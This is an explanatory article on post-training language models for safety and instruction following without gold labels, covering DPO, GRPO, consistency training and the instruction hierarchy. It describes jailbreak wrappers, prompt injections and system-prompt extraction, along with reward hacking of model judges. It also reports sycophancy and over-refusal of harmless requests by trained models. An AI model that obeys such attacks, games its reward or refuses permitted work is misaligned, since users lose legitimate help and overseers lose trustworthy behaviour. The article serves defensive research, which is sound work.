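# Training language models for safety and instruction following without gold labels

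## What is an oracle label, and what can take its place?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency but does not teach it to answer questions reliably. They then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Most post-training relies on examples that a person or a stronger model has marked as right. Such a mark is called an oracle label, or gold label. It can be a correct answer, a preference between answers or a verdict on safety, and it comes from outside the training process, which treats it as true. Gold labels are expensive and go out of date, so researchers have looked for self-generated supervision, a training signal that the model itself or an automatic procedure produces without a gold answer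 for each example.

The word "oracle" describes a label's role in training, not its quality. A contractor's hasty choice between two answers is an oracle label if the training process treats it as correct.

### One request, three kinds of label

Suppose a user asks a model to explain in two sentences why the sky is blue.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the gold label is the whole answer. For example, someone writes two good sentences about scattered sunlight, and training raises the probability of each word, given the request. To train OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and collected written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Models can also write the answers. Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes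 Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 whose first stage used about a million examples, most of them written by other models such as GPT-4o. Several newer recipes finish by merging specialist "teacher" models into a single student (nine teachers in the case of Kimi K3), and these teachers serve as oracles for the student, as the contractors did for InstructGPT.

Preference training asks less of the labeller. The model drafts two answers to the sky question, one of two sentences and one of five, and a person marks the better one. The gold label has shrunk to a single choice, which is often easier to get than a well-written answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on these choices with no scorer in between. For a request x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, it minimises

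loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and the training update is strongest on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

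Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way to use preferences, trains the model on scores from a separate reward model rather than directly on people's preferences. The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number. Developers fit it so that σ(score of A − score of B) matches the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B. Ouyang and colleagues fitted theirs to contractors' rankings on 33,000 prompts. In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the model samples responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the responses close to text that the reward model can score reliably.

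The last stage of InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. It would still be odd to call this stage label-free, because the reward model that scored the outputs was trained on the contractors' rankings. For any method that doesn't use a label for each example, it is therefore useful to check what the scorer was trained on.

A common way to run the RL stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Suppose the model writes four answers to the sky question. The one that keeps to two sentences scores 1 and the other three score 0. The group's average is 0.25 and its standard deviation is about 0.43, so the good answer gets an "advantage" of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each of the others gets about −0.6. Training then makes every word of the good answer more likely and every word of the others less likely, in proportion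 to their advantages, with a cap on the size of each update. If all four answers score the same, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the request.

Lambert explains that GRPO is appealing because it saves memory. The earlier standard algorithm, PPO, trains an extra copy of the model to predict how much reward to expect, while GRPO uses the group's average as its point of comparison. As a side effect, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to requests on which nearly every answer succeeds or nearly every answer fails, and some variants leave that step out. The most important property for replacing gold labels is that the arithmetic works with scores from any source. *DeepSeekMath* describes GRPO with scores from a reward model, but a program or the model's own confidence could supply them instead.

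### The behaviour at stake

Much of the research on training without gold labels concerns models that behave well on a request but misbehave when somebody changes the prompt. A clean prompt is an unmanipulated request that the model already handles as its developers want. A wrapped prompt is the same request with added or rewritten text that tends to make the model misbehave.

Sycophancy, agreeing with a user's stated opinion when it is wrong, is a mild case. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, give the example of a user who asks for 2 + 2 and mentions liking option A, which is 5. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help that it would refuse if asked directly. A maths tutor told to give only hints might decline to state an answer, then state it when a pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the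 answer aloud. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material that the model reads, such as a web page, to divert the model from its task. A recipe page might contain an instruction for any AI system to reply in rhyme, when the user only wanted the oven temperature.

Jailbreaks and injections often involve a conflict over whose instructions take priority. The instruction hierarchy ranks system instructions (from the company that provides the model) first, then developer instructions (from whoever builds an application on it), then the user's instructions, and finally text returned by tools. *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI project (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), writes this rule as a procedure. The procedure starts with every possible response and goes down the ranks, at each one keeping only the responses that also satisfy that rank's instructions. If no response would remain,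 it ignores the conflicting instructions. For example, if the system message forbids revealing the PIN 1234, the developer wants replies in French and the user asks for the PIN, the model should refuse in French.

An instruction's rank does not always depend on who gives it, however. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, also assigns a level of authority to each of its own policies. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that users cannot override the hard safety rules but can override many defaults. For example, a user who asks for a mocking "roast" of themselves should generally get one, despite a default policy against abuse.

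Attack success rate is the share of attacks that obtain the forbidden behaviour. If 12 of 100 attempts get the tutor to state the answer, the attack success rate is 12% and the defence rate is 88%. Either figure means little unless the reader knows what the attacks were. A static attack is prepared in advance, without access to the defended model. An adaptive attack is developed through repeated trials against that model, so a good defence rate against it is stronger evidence that the defence works.

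A model could reach a defence rate of 100% by refusing everything. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model over-refuses if it has read that the password is "harmony" and is not confidential, but still won't repeat it.

The way the two measures are combined can greatly change a model's overall score. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) averages the share of harmful prompts that get no unsafe answer and the share of benign prompts that get no needless refusal. On one set of disguised requests, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 6.7% on the harmful prompts and 100% on the benign ones before any extra training. The average is 53%, even though the model gave unsafe answers to almost all the harmful prompts. Irpan and colleagues rank their training runs by a harmonic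 mean, which stays low if either part is low and would be 13% for Qwen3-8B.

### Six substitutes

Researchers can replace the gold label without changing the rest of the training method. For example, Irpan and colleagues test ordinary DPO without having a person choose between the answers. The model's response to the clean prompt is the preferred answer, and its response to the wrapped prompt is the rejected one. They treat this as a baseline closely related to consistency training, which trains a model to behave on a wrapped prompt as it does on the clean one. The clean-prompt response is one of six sources of supervision that researchers have used instead of gold labels.

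| Source of the signal | What it replaces | What people must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| The model's response to the clean prompt | A written ideal answer, or the preferred answer in a pair | Clean prompts that the model already handles well, and ways of wrapping them |
| The model's internal activations on the clean prompt, i.e. the numbers it computes while reading | A written answer, and the labelled examples that many other activation-based defences need | The same pairs of prompts, preferably ending in a stretch of identical text |
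| The model's confidence in its own response | A reward model fitted to people's preferences | Prompts, and a starting model whose confident responses tend to be the safe ones |
| The model's judgement of its own behaviour | A written safety policy, and verdicts on individual responses | Sometimes a small set of prompts with the labels "harmful" and "benign" |
| A checker: a short program that decides whether a response obeys an instruction | A verdict from a person or a stronger model | Instructions that code can test, and a review of the programs |
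| Attacks generated during training | Attacks written in advance by human testers | An attacker model, a limit on its attempts, and a separate way to score the responses |

In the strict sense, self-supervision means that the training signal comes from the model in training, whether from its clean-prompt response, its activations, its confidence or its judgement. Many researchers also use the term loosely for any training without gold answers, even where a program or another model does the judging. Checkers and generated attacks are self-supervised only in this looser sense. A generated attack isn't really a label, since it only makes the question harder and something else has to mark the response. Guo and colleagues combine generated attacks with checkers. A separate attacker model, which has no safety guardrails and does not learn, writes a message that conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction,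 and a short Python program marks the response of the model in training. Another language model drafted the tasks and the marking programs, and people reviewed them at the end.

Published descriptions do not always keep to this distinction. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) train models to satisfy several constraints at once, such as a set format and a certain style. They call the method label-free, meaning it uses no human annotations, preference data or outside reward model. A program can check the format. For the style, the model answers the instruction once with the constraint and once without it, and a classifier learns to treat the first answer as obeying the constraint and the second as not obeying it. This part is self-supervision in the strict sense, and the resulting labels agreed closely with human annotation.

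The inputs, however, relied on an outside model, GPT-4o, which added the constraints to 3,000 collected instructions. Ren and colleagues state that their self-supervision covers outputs and labels, not instructions. To preserve general ability, they also mixed in 4,501 maths problems and 1,929 science questions. The reward for these depends on getting the correct answer, which comes from an existing dataset and is therefore a gold label. "Label-free" fairly describes how the model learns to follow constraints, but not the whole training mix.

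Other methods have smaller dependencies of this kind. In Wang and colleagues' method, the model drafts a safety guideline, revises it based on its own errors and picks the version that scores best by its own evaluation, but the process starts from a few prompts already labelled "harmful" or "benign". Consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues describe as "largely self-supervised", needs no new gold answers. But somebody has to know which part of a prompt is the wrapper, and the model's good behaviour on clean prompts comes from earlier training, which usually used labels.

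### History: consistency on unlabelled data

Consistency training grew out of semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) paraphrased unlabelled film reviews by translating them into French and back, then trained a classifier to make the same prediction for each paraphrase as for the original. In some experiments they skipped examples where the classifier's confidence was low, an early use of confidence as a filter. With 20 labelled reviews, their method reached an error rate of 4.2%, lower than that of the previous best model, which used 25,000. The method assumes that the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged, and consistency training on prompts makes the same assumption. A user's fondness for option A doesn't affect what 2 + 2 is, but added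 text that is relevant to the answer should change the response. Xie and colleagues also analysed how many labels the method needs. Alterations link examples into clusters, and consistency training spreads a label through its whole cluster, so a perfect classifier needs at least one labelled example in every cluster.

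## Why are gold labels costly for safety and instruction following?

The wages of the people who write safety labels are only part of the labels' cost, because the right label is harder to judge than in a task like classifying film reviews, and it may change over time. Most readers can tell whether a film review is favourable, and the right answer will be the same in five years.

### Money and labour

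*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) describes a large public labelling project at Peking University. Its 28 full-time annotators earned about $8 to $9 an hour, more than twice Beijing's minimum wage. They labelled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, marking which of 19 kinds of harm each involved and how severe it was. They also gave 166,800 preferences between answers to the same question.

Estimates of the price per label vary widely. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for some 39,000 to 45,000 examples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives $0.10 to $0.70 for a general preference pair. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), judging whether a TikTok comment is hate speech cost about $0.08 per comment. Even at $1.30 each, the preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF would cost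 about $217,000, which a large AI developer can easily afford.

Gold labels also take time and supervision, which are harder to buy. The Skywork annotation took nine months. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Peking University dataset, used more than 70 crowdworkers, and checking their labels became the project's main bottleneck because every checker had to consult the researchers often. PKU-SafeRLHF therefore used GPT-4 to check the labels first, and people rechecked a sample of those it passed.

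Even experienced annotators can produce labels that need rework. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024), OpenAI researchers asked annotators who had labelled similar prompts for months to rate four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7. The first model trained on these ratings refused every harmless request in the test set. The data had too few examples of harmless requests where a refusal was rated low, and the researchers had to fix it. In another experiment, some annotators preferred responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other countries.

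### Disagreement

About three people judged each exchange in BeaverTails. They agreed 82% of the time on whether it was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. Two people choosing at random would agree on about half of such comparisons. This low agreement is a problem for preference training, which learns from the comparisons.

Agreement in PKU-SafeRLHF was higher, at 82% to 88% between any two of the groups (crowdworkers, checkers, managers, researchers and GPT-4). However, the annotators saw GPT-4's recommended label and analysis before they decided, which may explain some of the agreement.

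People agree much less on subtler harms. *DisaBench* (2026) had annotators judge whether models' responses were harmful to disabled people. Their agreement averaged 0.31 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.09 for responses expressing pity.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) separates three causes of disagreement between annotators. An annotator may misunderstand the task, for example by labelling the user's question instead of the model's answer. The policy may be unclear, for example if it bans offensive language without specifying whether a teacher may quote some. Or the annotators may hold different values. Better training helps with the first cause and clearer wording with the second, but neither resolves the third. The usual practice of taking a majority vote hides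 which of the three caused the disagreement.

Training on an accurate preference label can also teach a model the wrong thing. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators marked the safer of two answers, even when neither was safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 of these pairs, and it judged 82% of the preferred answers unsafe. In HH-RLHF, another widely used dataset, it judged 87% of the rejected answers safe. Only 12% of the pairs from the two datasets combined had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. If GPT-4o-mini's verdicts are right, a pair that contrasts safe with unsafe behaviour costs about eight times the price of one label.

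### Harm to annotators

Safety labeling exposes annotators to disturbing text. The BeaverTails dataset includes material on child abuse, self-harm and terrorism, and its annotators marked 55% of some 334,000 readings as unsafe. Shared equally among 70 people, that is about 2,600 unsafe exchanges each. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) cites the harm this work can do to annotators as a reason to use model labels instead, even where models represent people's views less well. It does not measure that harm, and counting exposures can't show how many annotators suffer lasting effects.

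### Labels that go out of date

Irpan and colleagues describe two ways that stored answers become outdated. One is specification staleness, which occurs when a developer changes the rules after the answers were written, so that training teaches the old policy. Suppose a developer wanted its model to decline all questions about medicine doses, but now wants it to answer the ordinary ones. Every stored refusal of an ordinary question then trains the model to over-refuse. Mu and colleagues encountered this problem when a reward model trained on outdated safety data produced a chatbot that refused too many harmless requests.

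Capability staleness occurs when the answers come from an older, weaker model, so a better model learns to imitate worse answers. For example, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for an earlier project. They found mixed evidence that old answers degrade a newer model. Specification staleness is the more certain problem, because training a model on answers that break the current rules teaches it to break them.

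### Attacks without labelled answers

An attacker can use a new way of disguising a harmful request the day they invent it, but a defender has to notice it, collect examples and get answers labelled. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, argue that fixed datasets therefore miss both new attacks and the weaknesses of particular models.

One alternative is an automated loop that rewrites harmful requests, keeps the versions that work against the current model and builds preference pairs from that model's responses. It was tested on four small models after their existing safety training had been removed. The resulting models did 17% better on a collection of attack datasets than models trained on about 70,000 human-labelled examples from Peking University, with as little as one-eleventh of the data. This suggests that training on fresh attacks helps,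 but the attacks may not explain the whole gain, because the loop also replaced human labels with other models' judgements of safety and helpfulness.

Coverage also matters less when training generalises well. If labelled answers to some attacks teach a model to resist others, the dataset doesn't need examples of every new form of attack. The first work to train models on the instruction hierarchy found some evidence of this generalisation.

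### Answers without reasoning

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by their source. They needed target answers for prompts with agreeing instructions and for prompts with conflicting ones, and they generated most of these answers automatically.

For instructions that agreed with each other, the researchers used a method they called context synthesis. A model wrote a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. The researchers then placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, for example the request for a poem in the system message and the choice of language in the user message. The training target was the response to the whole request.

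Where the instructions conflicted, the researchers used context ignorance, which meant training the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranking instruction. For tasks such as summarising a text, they obtained this answer by adding a temporary system message that told the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They used GPT-4 to filter out cases in which the model had followed the injected instruction anyway, then trained the model on the remaining answers without the temporary message. For web browsing, they took existing examples with known answers and had an attacker model insert instructions into the search results. If a conflict left no way to proceed, they trained the model to refuse.

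Context ignorance is close to consistency training, with the conflicting instruction as the wrapper, but it still used GPT-4's verdicts and the existing browsing answers as oracle labels. The trained model's defence against attempts to extract its system message improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks, which is some evidence that not every attack needs its own labelled answers. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

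These target answers show the result of resolving a conflict but not how to resolve it. In one example, the task in the system message is to list the main verbs in a passage that contains an instruction to print a greeting. The gold answer is two verbs, and it leaves out the key step of recognising that the instruction is part of the passage and not a command. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a bare answer gives them no example of that reasoning to learn from.

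*Beyond Oracle* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this lack of intermediate steps as a limit of gold answers, along with the lack of a reward that a program can verify. RL can avoid the need for gold intermediate steps, because the model writes its own reasoning and only the final response needs a score. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder* (2025) uses this approach and reports gains of about 20 percentage points on tests with conflicting instructions. So models can learn to reason about conflicts without gold examples of the reasoning, although that result alone doesn't show that such examples would work worse.

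### Can a strong model do the labelling?

Using a strong model to write the labels would save money. Banerjee and colleagues produced preference pairs for one to two cents each, using one model to write the answers and another to choose between them. They then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human or synthetic pairs at matching budgets. A few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic data produced most of the available improvement, while the same money spent on human data did little. At $13,000, human data overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models on general helpfulness, but for none on summarisation. Neither task tests safety. Adding more synthetic data stopped helping well before spending reached $1,000, probably because a single small model had written all the answers.

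Mu and colleagues broke their safety policy into true-or-false statements about a response, such as "it contains an apology" or "it contains judgemental language". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers added a weighted sum of these estimates to the usual reward. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune that model's prompts.

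| Training signal for safety | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Model grader with 518 human labels | 97.3% | 97.0% |

These figures, from human evaluators, favour the model grader unless a developer cares far more about unsafe answers than about needless refusals. But the saving depends on having a strong grader. On the 518 responses, the largest model classified 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 44%.

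Labels written by a model are cheap, but they carry over the model's faults. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as low-noise and high-bias. Different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when many labels are combined, but a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so asking it again doesn't remove them. Banerjee and colleagues had their labelling model judge each helpfulness pair 32 times, and 92% of its votes matched its majority verdict. They caution that this consistency doesn't show that the model agrees with people.

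Using a different judge can change the labels considerably. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automated safety judges and found pairwise kappas of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66. Models are also less reliable on many of the cases that people disagree about. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of safety in South Asian languages, GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators was 0.71 on harmful instructions but 0.56 on ambiguous prompts. A model can therefore label many of the clear cases, but it helps less with the disagreements that make human labels expensive.

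These faults matter more when the judge's score is the reward in RL, because training then reinforces the responses the judge overrates. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task well. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a mild case. When GPT-4o-mini scored its reasoning, a small model often wrote informal, self-questioning text, perhaps because the judge gave that style credit for careful reasoning. Two other model judges rated the reasoning higher when the model was trained with deterministic checks instead, which also avoided the 25% of extra training time that GPT-4o-mini's scoring had added.

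OpenAI's Guo and colleagues avoided model judges when they designed rewards for instruction conflicts, because whether a response has given in to a jailbreak can be subjective, and a model judge's answer to such a question is open to reward hacking. They used checkers instead, so they left jailbreaks out of the training tasks. Their choice is compatible with the success of Mu and colleagues' grader, which answered narrow questions that people had checked in advance.

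### Where human labels are worth the price

Expert questions are one such case. Annotators following the PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines had to set aside questions that needed expert knowledge of coding, finance or physics, so the wages above don't cover labels for them. A model's labels on these questions are no safer to rely on unless an expert has tested the model on similar ones.

A small number of human labels can also guide a much larger automatic process, as the 518 responses did for Mu and colleagues. The Skywork project had people fully verify fewer than 500,000 preference pairs and curated tens of millions more automatically. According to the project, the human-verified pairs accounted for most of the improvement, though they made up only a couple of percent of the final data.

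Contested questions also need human annotators, because what counts as harm depends partly on who experiences it. In *DisaBench*, each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability. The annotators disagreed about 143 of 525 responses, and a fifth person settled these cases, judging 57 harmful and 86 safe. Harmful responses made up 17.5% of those the annotators had agreed on but 23.6% of all 525, so dropping the disputed responses would have understated the rate of harm.

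## How can a model's answer to a clean prompt teach it to resist a manipulated one?

Correcting some failures requires no new labels, because the model behaves well until somebody adds a few words to the prompt. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) uses the model's response to the clean prompt as the training target for the prompt with the added words. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* to reduce a kind of sycophancy in which a model writes plausible reasoning for whatever answer the user suggested and never mentions the suggestion.

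### Training on the clean answer

Suppose the question is which number is prime, 51 or 53. BCT has four steps:

1. Collect the clean prompt, which contains only the question.
2. Make a wrapped version by adding a sentence such as "I'm fairly sure it's 51."
3. Give the current model the clean prompt and record its response, for example that 51 is 3 × 17, so the answer is 53.
4. Fine-tune the model to give this recorded response to the wrapped prompt.

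The last step is ordinary SFT. If x̃ is the wrapped prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the recorded response, training minimises

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

As in the DPO formula, π is the probability under the model in training.

Nobody checks that 53 is correct. If the model had answered 51 to the clean prompt, BCT would have trained it to answer 51 whatever the user suggested. The method therefore adds no knowledge and depends on the model answering clean prompts well. But it also works on questions where people can't easily judge the answer. When Chua and colleagues steered GPT-3.5-Turbo towards wrong answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 27.2% of its responses argued coherently for the wrong answer. A person marking those responses might have approved many of them. BCT reduced the share to 15.1% without anyone marking the reasoning.

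The user's suggestion in the training data was random, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user proposed instead of learning to ignore it. The researchers had GPT-4 phrase the suggestion in 64 ways and varied its place in the prompt. They also mixed the 10,000 training pairs with 10,000 ordinary requests that the model itself had answered, so it would keep following instructions.

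The effect of a suggestion can be measured by how much more often a model chooses a particular wrong answer when the prompt points to it. On question sets outside the training data, this difference was 23 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) cut it to 3. A control model, trained on the same amount of text but with no suggestions in the prompts, still showed a difference of 16 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from including suggestions in the training prompts.

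BCT also helped with some misleading cues that were not in the training data. Across eight of these, the average difference fell from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control. The benefit was large when the prompt contained a worked example with a wrong answer (36 points to 10) but small when it contained a faulty argument (67 to 59). BCT barely reduced models' tendency to favour an answer because of its position in a list. No clean prompt exists for that fault, since the answers have to come in some order. BCT also did not make the model more consistent across paraphrases of a question.

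The side effects were small on most tests. Accuracy on clean prompts was 61.5%, compared with 62.9% before training and 61.1% for the control, and a general test of instruction following showed no loss. But accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistake, perhaps because a model that learns to disregard part of a prompt can also disregard parts that matter.

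### Refusing jailbreaks, and refusing too much

Irpan and colleagues applied BCT to jailbreaks as well as sycophancy. They trained four of Google's open Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. For the jailbreak data, they took direct harmful requests from a public test set and wrapped them in, for example, role-play, extra text before or after, or long lists of harmless requests.

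They then kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt but answered the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily the starting model refused. The filter removes pairs in which the model answers the harmful request even when asked directly, because training on them would teach it to be consistently unsafe. It also removes jailbreaks that the model already resists.

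The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. ClearHarm and WildguardTest consist of static jailbreaks, including both types that were in the training data and new ones. XSTest and WildJailbreak supply harmless prompts that look harmful. The text below discusses the other two training methods in the table.

| Training | ClearHarm: attack success | WildguardTest: attack success | XSTest: harmless prompts answered | WildJailbreak: harmless prompts answered |
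|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| SFT on an older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but the model also refused about 27% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, up from 2%. Its drop in compliance on XSTest is less certain, because XSTest has only 86 prompts and the error ranges overlap. The grader, a prompted copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also less reliable at spotting needless refusals than unsafe answers. On a sample of deliberately hard cases, it agreed with the researchers 79% of the time about needless refusals and 91% of the time about unsafe answers.

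The over-refusal is unsurprising because every jailbreak example trained the model to refuse, and none trained it to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Developers normally include such requests, but Irpan and colleagues left them out to compare the methods in isolation. They expect a better mix of data to solve the problem but didn't test this. Results for other models suggest that heavy over-refusal is avoidable. On Gemma 2 27B, BCT cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 3.5%, while the share of harmless prompts the model answered fell by less than 3 percentage points on each set.

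### Old answers and preference pairs

BCT's targets are always fresh, because the model being trained writes them. Irpan and colleagues compared them with stale targets, which older models had written. For sycophancy, the stale targets were GPT-3.5-Turbo answers from Chua and colleagues' project. Training on them lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on MMLU from 90.3% to 66.4%, and the share of wrong suggestions it resisted from 86.0% to 81.4%. With fresh targets, its accuracy was 89.1% and it resisted 89.2% of wrong suggestions. The gain in resistance was small because this model was not very sycophantic to begin with. Gemma 3 27B's resistance rose from 67.8% to 79.5%.

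On jailbreaks, neither stale answers nor BCT was clearly better, and they mostly struck different balances between safety and helpfulness. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on stale refusals from its immediate predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, let more attacks succeed than BCT did but caused far fewer needless refusals on WildJailbreak. For the two Gemma 3 models, the pattern was reversed. On the 4-billion-parameter model, stale answers cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for BCT, but led to more refusals of harmless prompts.

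The results on the two tasks likely differ partly because the models that supplied the stale answers differed in age. GPT-3.5-Turbo was much weaker than the model trained on its answers, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash was only one generation behind. Refusals are also easier to copy from a weaker model than worked answers to exam questions. All three models trained on stale refusals scored slightly lower on MMLU, a test of knowledge, than those trained with BCT, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. The stronger argument for fresh answers is that a developer that changes its rules can regenerate the targets from the updated model, which avoids specification staleness.

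DPO on the same pairs was less predictable than BCT. It was the best method against sycophancy on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, raising the share of wrong suggestions the model resisted from 48.9% to 72.0%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made sycophancy worse, lowering that share from 86.0% to 73.0%. Against jailbreaks, it often matched or beat BCT, but it usually made the model refuse more harmless requests than BCT did. So pushing the model away from its bad response, as well as towards the good one, is not a reliable improvement. Another alternative, activation consistency training (ACT), matches the model's internal activations instead of its words.

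### Why stored answers may teach surface forms

BCT raises the probability of every token in the recorded response, including those that form its opening phrase and set its tone. A model can reduce the training loss by learning to give a stock reply to prompts that resemble the training wrappers, without learning to ignore wrappers in general. The variety of wrappers therefore matters. Chua and colleagues reduced the average effect of cues outside the training data by 37% when they used 64 wordings of the user's suggestion, but by only 20% when they used one.

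Stored answers also don't teach a model to recover from a bad start. For the maths tutor asked to put the answer in a play, the stored response begins with a hint, and BCT trains the model to continue from that hint. If the model instead begins by setting the scene in a classroom, the training data doesn't cover what should come next. *PolicyAlign* (2026) calls this mismatch exposure bias. In its method, a copy of the model that can read a written safety policy supervises text that the model in training generates, so the supervision covers the situations that model actually gets into.

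*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) provides some evidence for this, though its teacher is a different model from the student. It used a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had safety training from the start to teach a model of the same size that had ordinary pretraining. The student became more robust when the teacher scored the student's own text than when the student was trained on the teacher's text. Training on the teacher's text could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety post-training would.

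Methods that don't use stored answers can also fail to generalize beyond data like their training data. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) studied models trained with gold labels on many wordings of the same task. One method also penalized the model for giving different outputs to different wordings. On both Llama models, this method produced the most consistent outputs on data like its training data, but it lost that advantage on new kinds of task. Training on varied wordings without the penalty usually did as well or better.

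### Scoring the model's own attempts

On-policy consistency training (OPCT) replaces the stored answer with a score for each token the model writes. "On-policy" means that the text comes from the model as it currently is, not from a copy saved before training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two identical copies of a model. One, the student, reads the wrapped prompt and writes a response. The other, the teacher, never changes. It reads the clean prompt followed by the student's response and computes how probable each token would have been. The teacher writes nothing itself. For each token yₜ the method computes

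δₜ = log π(yₜ | x̃, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the student, π₀ is the frozen teacher, x̃ is the wrapped prompt and x is the clean one. A positive value means that the token is more probable for the student than for the teacher, and training pushes its probability down. A negative value has the opposite effect.

The earlier question about prime numbers can serve as an example, with invented probabilities. The user has said that the answer is 51. After writing "the answer is", the student gives "51" a probability of 0.6, while the teacher, whose prompt omits the user's remark, gives it 0.05. Then δ = ln(0.6 / 0.05) = ln 12 ≈ 2.48, so training makes "51" less likely. Elsewhere in the response, the student writes that 51 is 3 × 17. It gives the token "3" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, so δ = ln(0.3 / 0.9) ≈ −1.10, and training makes that token more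 likely. If the two probabilities are equal, δ is zero and the token needs no correction.

The sum of these values, averaged over the student's responses, is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's behaviour on the wrapped prompt is from the teacher's on the clean one. It is zero only when the two match. Minimising it makes the student favour responses to which the teacher gives high probability, without requiring it to reproduce every response the teacher might have written.

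This is much more detailed feedback than basic GRPO gives, where every token in a response shares one advantage. It also covers responses that start badly, because the student gets a score for whatever it wrote. The scores may be less useful late in a response, though. Irpan and colleagues cite the hypothesis that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. If so, a teacher given a response that already partly complies might also assign a high probability to the rest, and the most useful corrections would come near the beginning.

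### Results for sycophancy and jailbreaks

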